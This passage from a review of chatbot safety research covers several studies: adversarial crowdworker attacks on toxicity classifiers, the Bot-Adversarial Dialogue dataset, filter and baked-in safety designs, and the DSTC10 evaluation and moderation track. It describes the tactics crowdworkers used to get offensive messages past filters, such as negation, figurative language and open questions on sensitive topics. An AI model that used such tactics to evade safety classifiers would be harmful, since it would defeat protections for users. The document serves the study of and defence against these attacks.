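| Trained on Reddit comments, chosen by forum only | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on Reddit comments, chosen by forum, word list and Wikipedia classifier | 90.1% | 92.0% |

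The Wikipedia classifier missed more than half of the sensitive utterances, although it was almost always right when it flagged one. Two differences between the datasets probably explain many of the misses. The median Wikipedia comment had 23 words, while the median chatbot utterance had only four. The chatbot dataset's annotators also counted more things as sensitive, including sexual requests that attack nobody.

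The new classifier's recall is impressive given that some of its training labels came from the two weak methods at the top of the table. Khatri and colleagues suggest that Reddit comments helped because they are conversational, like the test utterances. They report an F1 of 95.5% for the new classifier, but this figure seems to average over harmless utterances as well. The classifier's precision and recall give an F1 of about 91% for the unsafe class, compared with 58% for the Wikipedia classifier.

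Some of its flags are also debatable. The researchers count it as a success that the classifier flagged a remark calling Santa Claus an elaborate lie. That remark might upset a child but would be harmless in most adult conversations. None of the classifiers caught a sarcastic compliment about someone's education.

### Building, breaking and fixing a classifier

Forum comments have another weakness as training data. People who want to provoke a chatbot can try one message after another until something gets past the filter, and a fixed dataset contains few messages written that way. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, collected such messages on purpose. They worked in a cycle:

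1. They trained a classifier, based on BERT, on Wikipedia comments.
2. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. They had two attempts at each of five points, and could see the classifier's verdict after each attempt.
3. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages together with the Wikipedia comments.
4. Crowdworkers then tried to fool the new classifier, and the cycle began again.

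Each of three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original Wikipedia classifier and the most recent one. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 messages by asking crowdworkers for offensive messages without requiring them to get past a classifier. In both cases, "offensive" meant unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online.

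In a blind comparison of 100 messages from each collection, 13% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, while none of the first-round adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23% versus 12%) and figurative language (19% versus 11%), and more often required world knowledge to understand (14% versus 8%). Crowdworkers had evidently realized that the Wikipedia classifier relied on offensive words, so they expressed the same hostility without them.

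The classifier became harder to fool with each round. Crowdworkers averaged 4.56 points out of five in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Dinan and colleagues built the tests by mixing each offensive message with nine safe ones from the ConvAI2 conversations. The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Trained on Wikipedia only | With ordinary messages added | With adversarial messages added |
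|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from how the researchers built the test and don't mean that the classifiers failed completely. A message entered the adversarial collection only if the Wikipedia classifier had marked it as safe, so that classifier missed every offensive message in the test, and its recall and F1 are both zero. The classifier retrained after round 1 scored zero on round 2 for the same reason, and the one retrained after round 2 scored zero on round 3.

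The two retrained classifiers in the last two columns make a better comparison, since crowdworkers had not written the test messages to fool either of them. Over all three rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary messages had an F1 of 41.8, and the one trained on adversarial messages had an F1 of 67.6. In round 3 alone, they caught 8% and 50% of the offensive messages, respectively.

This still slightly favors the adversarial classifier, because it had trained on messages that crowdworkers wrote under the same rules. Crowdworkers also never attacked it in a fourth single-message round, where by the same logic it would have scored zero on the messages that fooled it. The result shows that the classifier became harder to fool, and the crowdworkers' falling scores support this, but the F1 of 67.6 does not predict how it would do against the next group of attackers.

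The improvement also brought more false alarms. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, lowering F1 from 83.3 to 78.0. The classifier caught more attacks but wrongly flagged many more harmless comments. In the adversarial tests, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe messages, compared with about 1% for the classifier trained on ordinary messages. Those safe messages were friendly small talk, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in a heated but acceptable argument.

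### Why the conversation matters

Dinan and colleagues then gave crowdworkers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive message that the best single-message classifier would miss. This was easier, and the average score rose from 1.6 points to 2.89. Crowdworkers could use the conversation to suggest something offensive without saying it outright, and their messages were shorter.

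The researchers trained several classifiers on 3,000 of these messages, with and without the preceding conversation. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of a basic model that averages the vectors of all the words from 37.1 to 23.6, since averaging mixes the words of the message with everything said before it. BERT improved from 56.8 to 60.5 with the conversation, and to 66.4 when the researchers also marked which words belonged to the latest message.

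Even these conversations were between two people. The next step was to collect conversations with the chatbots that a classifier would have to protect.

### Provoking the chatbot itself

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers try to draw unsafe replies out of chatbots. Most of the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on politer conversations that crowdworkers had written. Each conversation had 14 messages. After every reply, the crowdworker guessed what share of people would consider it unsafe, and at least three other people later checked the labels.

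The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. For example, when a user asked about a chatbot's least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

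Many crowdworkers began by swearing at the chatbot, which existing classifiers could detect. When Xu and colleagues' instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the crowdworkers wrote fewer unsafe messages and got more unsafe replies. They also got better at eliciting unsafe replies as a conversation went on and with practice over several conversations.

The researchers trained a classifier on BAD, the Wikipedia comments and both of Dinan and colleagues' single-message collections. It reads a message along with the conversation before it, and its F1 for the unsafe class was 80.8 on held-out BAD conversations. Three classifiers that Xu and colleagues had trained without BAD scored between 60.7 and 61.5, and Dinan and colleagues' classifier that reads the conversation scored 48.3.

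Most of this gain came from training on the new kind of data, which added about 17 points, while context added only 2.5. When Xu and colleagues trained the same classifier on BAD messages without the preceding conversation, F1 was still 78.3. Both versions had an advantage over classifiers that had never trained on BAD, because their training data came from the same crowdworking task and the same chatbots as the test. On the Wikipedia comments and on Dinan and colleagues' two single-message tests, the classifier's F1 was 1.5 to 2 points lower than that of a classifier of the same size trained without BAD.

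### The two-stage system

A classifier only labels messages, so a developer has to decide what the chatbot does when one is unsafe. Xu and colleagues used a two-stage system, in which the chatbot writes replies as usual and a separate classifier checks the conversation:

1. The classifier checks the user's message. If the message is unsafe, the system sends a prepared reply.
2. If the message is safe, the chatbot writes a reply and the classifier checks that too.
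3. If the reply is safe, the user receives it. Otherwise the system sends a prepared reply in its place.
4. Whichever reply the user receives becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can respond sensibly to what the user says next.

The researchers tried two kinds of prepared reply. The first was a fixed line that apologised for not knowing what to say and thanked the user for sharing. The second changed the subject by suggesting one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. They mostly used the second, because raters found it more engaging in a related experiment.

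To measure safety, Xu and colleagues took 180 BAD conversations, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge each reply. They tested BlenderBot alone and with several filters. The "general" classifier was trained on the Wikipedia comments and on Dinan and colleagues' two collections of single messages. The topic classifier flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships, whether or not the message was offensive.

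| Filter added to BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to hostile conversations | Subject changed in ordinary chat | Raters who preferred it to unfiltered BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| General classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| BAD classifier | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| General and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
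| BAD and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The improvement from 55.0% to 94.4% is far too large to be chance. But the 94.4% comes from only 180 replies, ten of which were unacceptable, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 90% and 97%.

The comparison between the top filters is uneven. The 180 conversations came from attacks on six chatbots, 30 from each. One of the six was BlenderBot with the general classifier, so 30 of the conversations were attempts to get past that filter, but nobody had attacked BlenderBot with the BAD classifier. This imbalance is a milder form of the problem that produced the zeros in Dinan and colleagues' tests.

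When crowdworkers attacked the chatbots to collect BAD, 29.4% of unfiltered BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 9.9% when it had the general classifier. The crowdworkers could adapt to each chatbot, as real users can, so this is good evidence that a filter helps against determined users. Xu and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare chatbots closely, because the crowdworkers' skill varied over time. They have no such figure for the BAD classifier.

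*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the same work, added an easier test. The systems replied to 180 comments from the Wikipedia test set, none of them written to provoke a chatbot. Raters found 67.8% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable without a filter, and between 97.8% and 98.3% with any of four safety filters. All four filters had been trained on Wikipedia comments, so the test closely matched their training data.

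### Did the filter make conversation worse?

A chatbot that changes the subject after every message would be safe but dull, so Xu and colleagues also measured engagingness with ACUTE-Eval. In this method, a rater reads two conversations, each between a person and a different chatbot, and answers "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Li, Weston and Roller (2019) found in *ACUTE-EVAL* that these comparisons often revealed differences that ratings on a scale missed. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) had used the same method in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* to evaluate the original BlenderBot.

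Raters preferred BlenderBot with the BAD classifier in 47% of comparisons and unfiltered BlenderBot in 53%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the filter did not affect engagingness. The strength of that conclusion depends on the number of comparisons, which they do not give but which can be roughly estimated from their other significance results. They report a 60–40 split as significant, which takes at least about 97 judgements in a standard test, and a 55–45 split as not significant, which means there were fewer than about 385. If every pair of chatbots had a similar number of judgements, the number was probably between these two. The developers of *LEGOEval* (2021), a toolkit for this kind of test, collected 114 judgements when they repeated an earlier comparison between BlenderBot and Google's Meena.

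With 114 judgements, a result of 47% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true share of people who prefer the filtered chatbot could be as low as 38%, which would be a noticeable loss. With 380 judgements, it could be as low as 42%. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

The other comparisons make it less likely that safety measures in general made conversation much worse. Xu and colleagues compared 12 safer versions of BlenderBot with the original, and for ten of them raters showed no significant preference. Raters chose those ten in 48.9% of comparisons on average. If the loss in quality were large, more of these results should have been well below 50%.

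However, the filters had little opportunity to make the conversations worse. Raters judged ordinary, friendly conversations, in which the system with the BAD classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies. At that rate, only about one in 50 conversations with seven chatbot replies would contain a change of subject. In the other 49, raters were comparing BlenderBot with itself, so a result close to 50% was to be expected. The low rate of false alarms benefits users who make small talk, but the test doesn't show how annoying the filter would be to someone who wants to discuss a war or a bereavement.

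Even the false-alarm rates are rough. The chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of replies with the topic classifier alone and in 4.8% when the BAD classifier was added. On the same conversations, a second filter could not reduce the number of flags, so the drop must come from differences between the conversations. The two systems that changed the subject in 8.0% of replies had engagingness results of 37% and 50%, a difference Xu and colleagues could not explain. They preferred the safety classifiers for a real chatbot because the topic classifier was the only filter with a significant loss of engagingness.

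### Training the chatbot to do without a filter

A two-stage system requires the developer to run two models, and anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to build the classifier's judgements into the chatbot itself, an approach they call "baked-in" safety.

A chatbot like BlenderBot learns from pairs of a conversation and a person's reply. Before training, the researchers ran a safety classifier over these pairs. If it flagged either the last message of the conversation or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. For example, if someone answered an insult with another insult, they replaced the answer with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the chatbot on the altered data in the usual way and no longer needed the classifier.

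The simpler alternative is to delete the flagged pairs. But a chatbot trained that way has no examples of how to respond when a user is offensive, and chatbots of this kind often copied the user's words. In experiments with a smaller model, a classifier flagged 6.8% of the model's replies to Reddit conversations after training with the flagged pairs deleted, compared with 0.2% after baked-in training at a suitable setting.

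The researchers varied how often training used altered pairs relative to unaltered ones. Raising this weight from 0.1 to 1.5 for the full-size BlenderBot increased the share of Reddit conversations in which it changed the subject from 0.2% to 66.1%, and reduced the share of replies that the automatic classifier flagged from 7.5% to 0.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the chatbot declining more often to talk about what the user had raised.

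Human raters found that baking in safety by altering the chatbot's training data worked better than no safety measure but less well than a filter. On the 180 hostile conversations, 75.6% of replies were acceptable when Xu and colleagues used the general classifier to alter the data, and 87.2% were acceptable when they used it as a filter. With a variant of that classifier, trained on additional messages that an earlier classifier had labelled, the figures were 78.3% for altered data and 83.9% for the filter.

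Raters preferred these two chatbots to the original for engagingness in 46% and 49% of comparisons, which again was not a significant loss. A version that had learned to give the canned apology instead of changing the subject was preferred in 40%, which was a significant loss.

A third chatbot learned to change the subject from the start of its training, not just in a final stage. In Xu and colleagues' automatic tests, it changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit conversations. Most of these conversations were probably harmless, since the automatic classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies that people had written. The chatbot could not hold a conversation about the subjects people discuss on Reddit. Yet when raters judged engagingness, they preferred it to the original in 45% of comparisons, which was not a significant difference. The test missed the problem because raters were judging small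 talk, in which the chatbot never changed the subject.

This chatbot was not especially safe either. Only 68.3% of its replies to the 180 hostile conversations were acceptable, the lowest of the three baked-in chatbots. It may have learned to recognise the style of a Reddit post better than it recognised danger. Its early training mixed Reddit conversations with changes of subject, and its later training used polite conversations, so style would have been a useful clue. This could also explain why all its replies to the Wikipedia comments in the 2021 test were acceptable.

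The other two baked-in chatbots may have had a similar problem. The 2020 version of the study reports that they changed the subject in 66.1% and 53.2% of Reddit conversations, while the 2021 version reports 95.8% and 94.1%. The engagingness and hostile-conversation results are the same in both versions.

### When the filter also does the grading

Xu and colleagues used automatic classifiers for some of their safety measurements, but not for two-stage systems, because a chatbot filtered and graded by the same classifier will get a perfect safety score. The filter has already removed every reply the classifier would flag, so any harmful replies that remain are ones it labels as safe.

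Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and a filter catches 80 of those and replaces them with harmless lines. The other 20 reach users, so the true rate of harm is 2%. Ignoring false alarms, different ways of grading the filtered replies would give these results:

| Who grades the filtered replies | Harmful replies found | Measured rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect human rater | 20 | 2.0% |
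| The classifier used as the filter | 0 | 0.0% |
| A different classifier that catches 80% of harm and makes unrelated mistakes | 16 | 1.6% |
| A different classifier that misses 15 of the same 20 replies | 5 | 0.5% |

Using a different classifier as the grader only partly solves the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that the result then depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. Classifiers trained on the same Wikipedia comments are likely to miss many of the same offensive messages.

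Baked-in chatbots have a weaker version of this problem. Xu and colleagues considered automatic grading reasonable for them because they no longer run a classifier. But the classifier used to alter their training data and the one used to grade their replies had both been trained on Wikipedia comments and on Dinan and colleagues' messages. Any harm that both classifiers missed would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the results.

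A year later, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested a setup in which one classifier filtered a model's output and another graded it (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They used a general language model that continues a piece of text, not a chatbot. Their filter was a classifier trained on online comments. The model wrote up to four continuations and returned the first that the filter scored as almost certainly harmless, or the best of the four if none qualified. The Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's service for scoring toxicity, graded the results.

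Given a harmless opening text, the model had a 44% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, according to the Perspective API. The filter reduced this to 5%, and combining it with strict filtering of the training data reduced it to 1%. Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. But when text from a heavily filtered model got a high toxicity score, the raters often disagreed with the score. A working filter should produce this pattern, because it removes most of the truly toxic text, and harmless text that the API misjudges then makes up more of what remains. Lowering the score further might mostly remove harmless text.

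Toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag text that mentions certain groups, such as gay people, or that is written in African-American English, even when the text is harmless. Welbl and colleagues found that reducing a language model's toxicity scores made it worse at modelling text about and by marginalised groups, including positive text. Toxicity scores don't measure this decline because they cover only the text that the model still produces.

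## The 2021 competition on evaluation and moderation

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC) is a series of research competitions that began in 2013. One track of its tenth edition, DSTC10, covered both evaluation and moderation. The first task was to build quality scorers, and the second was to build chatbots that could recognise a toxic message and answer it politely. Nine teams entered the first task and none entered the second, so the organisers, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, tried some existing chatbots on it themselves (*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, 2021).

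### Fourteen public datasets and five hidden ones

The organisers gave the teams 14 public datasets with human ratings, including those collected for USR, GRADE and FED. The smallest had about 125 whole conversations and the largest had 40,000 replies from Twitter. Teams could use any existing model or collection of conversations, but could not train a scorer directly on human quality scores. The organisers reasoned that such a scorer would overfit and do badly on new kinds of conversation, as ADEM had. Teams could still use the public ratings to check and adjust their scorers.

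The final ranking depended only on five hidden test sets. One contained only replies written by people. For two others, people had chosen the better of two replies, and the organisers rated each reply by the share of comparisons it won. The organisers made the last two sets for the competition, using 500 excerpts each from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Eight chatbots of varying quality replied to each excerpt, and four people rated each reply for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance.

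The baseline was a simple scorer called Deep AM-FM. Half of it measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the latest message, and the other half uses the language model GPT-2 to score how well the reply follows from the conversation. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings. The organisers multiply correlations by 100, so they give the winning result as 29.6%.

| Entry | Public datasets | Hidden test sets |
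|---|---|---|
| Team 5 | 0.389 | 0.296 |
| Team 8 | 0.394 | 0.282 |
| Team 1 | 0.337 | 0.278 |
| Team 9 | 0.314 | 0.269 |
| Team 6 | 0.392 | 0.269 |
| Team 3 | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Baseline | 0.137 | 0.184 |
| Team 4 | 0.130 | 0.103 |
| Team 2 | 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Team 7 | 0.522 | 0.023 |

The order at the top depends on how the organisers calculated the average. They averaged 11 correlations, one for each quality in each test set, and eight of the 11 came from the two new sets. If each of the five test sets had counted equally, Team 1 would have won with 0.306, ahead of Team 5 with 0.285. Team 1 scored much higher than Team 5 on the replies written by people (0.277 against 0.117), but that set counted for only one-eleventh of the average.

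### The team that fell from first to last

Team 7 had the best result on 11 of the 14 public datasets, but it was the worst entry in the competition. Its scores had almost no relation to human ratings on any of the hidden datasets, so the public results would have misled a developer choosing a scorer.

The organisers describe the methods of five teams, but not Team 7's, so the cause is unclear. The pattern fits a scorer that overfitted to the public ratings. However, such a scorer often keeps some of its ability on new data, and a mistake in the submitted file would also produce correlations near zero.

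The other teams' results are a better guide to how well scorers generalise. *Overview of the Tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (Yoshino, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later account of the competition, puts the average drop from the public to the hidden datasets at about 31%, including Team 7's drop of 96%. Without Team 7, the average is 23%. The other eight teams also ranked in a fairly similar order on the public and hidden datasets, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Including Team 7 reduces this to 0.27.

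Even the 23% may not all be due to overfitting, because the hidden datasets could have been harder. The baseline did about a third better on them, which seems to count against this, but Yoshino and colleagues suggest that overlap in the data may have helped it. The organisers had adapted its language models to conversations from Topical-Chat and ConvAI2, which are close to those in the hidden datasets.

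### How the leading teams combined scorers

The top three teams all combined several scorers, as Yeh and colleagues had recommended. Team 1 combined an improved DynaEval with two other scorers, and chose the weights according to the type of conversation. The winners, Team 5, describe their method in more detail (Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*). They used seven scorers in five groups:

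- **Fluency.** This scorer learned to tell normal replies from ones with shuffled, missing or repeated words.
- **Relevance.** This one learned to tell real replies from false ones. To get a false reply of medium difficulty, the team drew ten at random, sorted them by similarity to the real reply and took one from the middle.
- **Topic coherence.** This is the keyword graph from GRADE, without the part that processes the full text.
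- **Engagement.** This scorer learned from human engagement scores for 13,124 replies.
- **Specificity.** These three scorers use USR's method of hiding words to measure how hard each word of a reply is to guess.

To set the weights, the team took a sample of 300 conversations from each public dataset and measured how well each scorer correlated with the human ratings of each quality. They changed negative correlations to zero and then used this formula:

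weight of scorer k = Sₖᵈ / (sum of Sᵈ over all scorers)

Sₖ is the scorer's correlation, and a larger d shifts more of the weight to scorers with higher correlations. For three scorers with correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when d = 1, and 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 when d = 2. The team then averaged the weights for each quality over the public datasets.

Setting d to 2 worked best on the hidden data, with an average correlation of 0.310 by the team's own calculation. The organisers reported 0.296, and neither paper explains the difference. Equal weights gave 0.276, so fitting the weights to the public data helped. Choosing a separate d for every quality in every dataset lost part of that gain, giving 0.296.

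Human ratings influenced the winning scorer through its weights, despite the ban on training, and the engagement scorer had trained on human ratings directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the ban to cover only the 14 public datasets, although the organisers' wording is broader. Including the engagement scorer probably did not change who won, because the average without it was still 0.301, just above the 0.299 that the team lists for second place.

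Removing the other scorers one at a time shows that the human ratings depended mostly on topic coherence and relevance. The average fell to 0.278 without topic coherence and to 0.295 without relevance. Without either, it fell to 0.111, because none of the remaining scorers compares the reply with the conversation. Removing specificity made almost no difference. The team noticed that many replies in the test sets were very specific but unrelated to the conversation.

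According to the winners, each team had to submit a single score per reply for the final test, even though raters had judged some replies on four qualities. A score that mostly measures relevance therefore measures other qualities poorly. On the PersonaChat set, the winning entry's scores had a correlation of 0.548 with relevance but 0.220 with grammar. On the Topical-Chat set, their correlation with grammar was 0.090, about half the baseline's.

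Team 8, which came second, called its scorer IM². The competition version combined four scorers: GRADE, one that detects garbled replies, one that measures how predictable each word is, and one trained to detect when a message and its reply had been swapped. The team's paper *IM2* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version with nine scorers in three groups, weighted 0.65 for how well a reply fits the conversation, 0.22 for basic language quality and 0.13 for interest.

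The later version of IM² reached 0.351 on the competition's test sets, up from 0.282, though the test sets were no longer hidden by then. Two of its new scorers had trained directly on the ratings in the public datasets, a practice the competition had banned, so training on ratings does not have to ruin a scorer's performance on other data. But the 0.351 comes from using a different part of IM² for each quality. With a single score for all qualities, the later version reached 0.306, only slightly better than the competition's winner.

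Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two further datasets. IM² had a correlation of 0.794 on the first and 0.206 on the second, which came from the previous year's DSTC. The correlation for HolisticEval, another scorer, fell from 0.765 to 0.003. The first dataset was released with HolisticEval, which may have given that scorer an advantage on it.

### Do raters disagree too much for a scorer to do better?

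Agreement between raters varied widely, and correlations of about 0.3 look less disappointing where it was low. The Spearman correlation between raters was 0.298 for how understandable PersonaChat replies were and 0.836 for how relevant replies to film dialogue were. The organisers report agreement on other datasets as kappa or alpha, which are not directly comparable.

Disagreement limits a scorer because it makes the target noisy. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted what people think on average would not match the average of three or four particular raters. But the agreement between two raters is not the limit, because averaging several ratings cancels out some of the noise. If two raters correlate at r and the researchers average k of them, the highest correlation a perfect scorer could expect is roughly:

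√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a ceiling of this kind and distinguishes it from human performance, which is how well a typical rater matches the others. The gap between the two can be large. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a study of speaking tests with 80 raters, in which pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average and a single rater matched the consensus at about 0.6, but the ceiling for a perfect scorer was 0.99.

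Applied to three of the competition's public datasets, the formula gives these rough ceilings:

| Dataset | Raters per reply | Agreement between raters | Ceiling | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog replies from GRADE | 8 to 10 | 0.423 | 0.92 | 0.334 |
| Twitter | 10 | 0.476 | 0.95 | 0.179 |
| Film dialogue | 3 | 0.836 | 0.97 | 0.332 |

Team 7's correlation on the DailyDialog data was 0.644, well above the agreement between raters, so that agreement did not limit the correlation a scorer could reach. The winning team also did no better where raters agreed more. On the two new test sets, the raters had an alpha of 0.688 after the organisers filtered the ratings, which implies a ceiling of about 0.95 on the correlation, but the winning team averaged 0.375 and 0.237. Disagreement lowers the ceiling more when few people rate each reply. Even with three raters and an agreement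 of 0.298, though, the ceiling is 0.75. That is far above what any team achieved on the hidden data, so most of the shortfall came from the scorers.

### The moderation task

The organisers designed the second task in response to Xu and colleagues' two-stage system, which changes the subject when a user is offensive. They point out that this isn't always good enough. A customer who swears about a late delivery still needs an answer about the delivery. They therefore asked for chatbots that reply politely and keep the conversation going.

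The training data consisted of about 162,000 pairs of messages from film scripts, Twitter and Reddit in which the first message was toxic and the reply was not. The pairs were found with a commercial classifier from Microsoft Azure, then checked against a list of 320 common swear words to reduce mistakes.

The method favours crude language. The organisers define toxicity as the use of words common in offensive speech, whether or not the speaker means to offend, so a friendly message with a swear word could count. This definition would probably leave out polite hostility, although Dinan and colleagues had shown two years earlier that people turn to it when a filter blocks swearing. A reply without toxic words can also be a poor answer to abuse.

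### Seven annotators and a kappa of 0.1

To see how good the human replies were, seven annotators labelled 1,290 of the pairs. Three were in the United States, three in Europe and one in Asia. They could see only the toxic message and the reply, and chose one of three labels:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply defuses or deflects the toxicity, is reasonable and non-committal, or could safely come from a company's chatbot |
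| 0 | A less restricted chatbot might say it, it needs a small edit, or the toxic message is unclear but the reply would work in general |
| −1 | Either message is ungrammatical or too long, neither is good enough, or the reply is too general to be engaging or to discourage more toxicity |

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.1. All seven annotators chose the same label for just 19 pairs. The organisers attribute the low agreement to cultural differences over swear words, intentions and which replies were usable.

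The instructions are a more likely main cause. If the reply to the angry customer is "I hear you," it calls for a 1 because it is reasonable and non-committal, but also a −1 because it is too general to be engaging. An excellent reply could get a −1 because the message before it was too long. The instructions give no label for a reply that is itself abusive. One annotator might give it a 0, since a less restricted chatbot might say it, and another a −1, since it would encourage more abuse. The organisers left out examples to avoid biasing the annotators, so each had to settle such cases alone.

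The votes suggest that the middle label, 0, was especially unclear. No pair got more than four of its seven votes for 0, and only four pairs got that many. The classifier and the word list had already removed most replies with openly toxic words, so the annotators were mainly judging how useful each reply was, which is harder to agree on than whether it contains an insult.

If culture were the main cause, the three Americans should have agreed with one another more than with the three Europeans, but the organisers do not report this comparison. Because only one annotator was in Asia, nobody could separate that person's taste from a regional difference.

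The organisers cite *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) to support their explanation, but everyone who labelled tweets for that study was from the United States. Those annotators also often disagreed about what was offensive, even after the researchers had removed careless work. Leonardelli and colleagues attributed this to ambiguous tweets, missing context and personal opinions. Their results are evidence that people can disagree sincerely without coming from different cultures.

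A larger study, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), shows how researchers could test whether culture affects annotation. Five people from each of five English-speaking countries read definitions and examples, then labelled each of 1,580 posts as hateful or not. The study took the majority label for each country and compared the countries with randomly drawn groups of annotators. Countries agreed with each other significantly less than random groups did, so culture matters. But even the two countries that differed most, Singapore and South Africa, agreed on 74% of posts. If each country called about half the posts hateful, that would be a kappa of 0.48. Majority votes are steadier than individual ones, so individual annotators would probably agree less than this, but culture alone still seems unlikely to produce a kappa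 as low as 0.1.

### Which chatbot answered best

The organisers next picked 359 toxic messages on which the annotators had mostly agreed about the human reply, and gave them to three chatbots. The first, the baseline for the task, was DialoGPT with further training on the organisers' data. The second was BlenderBot 2.0 with its safety layer, a descendant of the system Xu and colleagues had tested. The third was GPT-3, given an opening line describing a helpful and very friendly assistant.

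For 160 of the messages, seven annotators compared the chatbots' replies two at a time, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They chose the better reply, called a tie if both were good, or marked both as unsuitable. They also flagged any reply that was toxic or might encourage the user to misbehave. A smaller set of comparisons included the original human replies.

| Source of replies | Won | Tied | Both unsuitable | Lost | Flagged |
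|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 with safety layer | 44.3% | 14.6% | 21.2% | 19.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-3 | 27.3% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| DialoGPT | 17.9% | 14.1% | 26.5% | 41.6% | 13.8% |
| People | 44.3% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 16.2% | 7.8% |

BlenderBot 2.0 won 69% of the comparisons that had a winner, GPT-3 45% and DialoGPT 30%. BlenderBot 2.0 was thus both the safest chatbot and the most popular, so a chatbot can be safer than its competitors and still be preferred. The safety layer may not be responsible for this result, because the three chatbots differed in many other ways and the organisers did not test BlenderBot 2.0 without the layer.

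Annotators did not always prefer the safer chatbot. They flagged GPT-3's replies slightly more often than DialoGPT's but preferred GPT-3's much more often. They also flagged 7.8% of the human replies, although the classifier and the word list had passed all of these as non-toxic.

### Automatic measures saw little difference

The organisers also compared the chatbots' replies to all 359 messages with the original human replies, using BLEU and three other automatic measures. ROUGE is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both replies. BERTScore uses BERT to compare the meanings of words. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further on human ratings. Higher scores are better on all four measures.

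| Chatbot | Comparisons won | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 | 44.3% | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.836 | −1.183 |
| GPT-3 | 27.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.831 | −1.201 |
| DialoGPT | 17.9% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.832 | −1.180 |

People ranked the chatbots clearly, but the automatic scores were almost identical and sometimes disagreed with the human ranking. DialoGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT, and had the highest BLEURT score of all the chatbots. It was trained on replies from the same sources as the references, so it may have picked up their style.

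All four measures depended on a single reference reply, and some of the references in this test were bad. Of the 359 pairs, 62 were labelled −1, so for about one message in six, a chatbot scored higher if its reply resembled one that most annotators had rejected.

Scorers that need no reference would avoid this problem but could favour replies that stay close to the abusive message. Half of the first task's baseline measures how similar a reply is to the latest message. If that message is "You're an idiot", then "No, you're the idiot" would probably score higher than "Let's start again." The leading teams' scorers also depended heavily on whether a reply stays on topic, which would count against a change of subject. The organisers report no results for these scorers on the moderation replies, although such results would have directly tested whether a quality scorer can recognise a good answer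 to abuse.

Yoshino and colleagues later wrote that the moderation task was "just scratching the surface" and that avoiding toxic words was only a first step. The next edition's track, described in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2023), covered only quality scoring. The 2025 competition, which Mendonça and colleagues describe, included safety again, but teams had to detect unsafe content and no longer had to reply to it.

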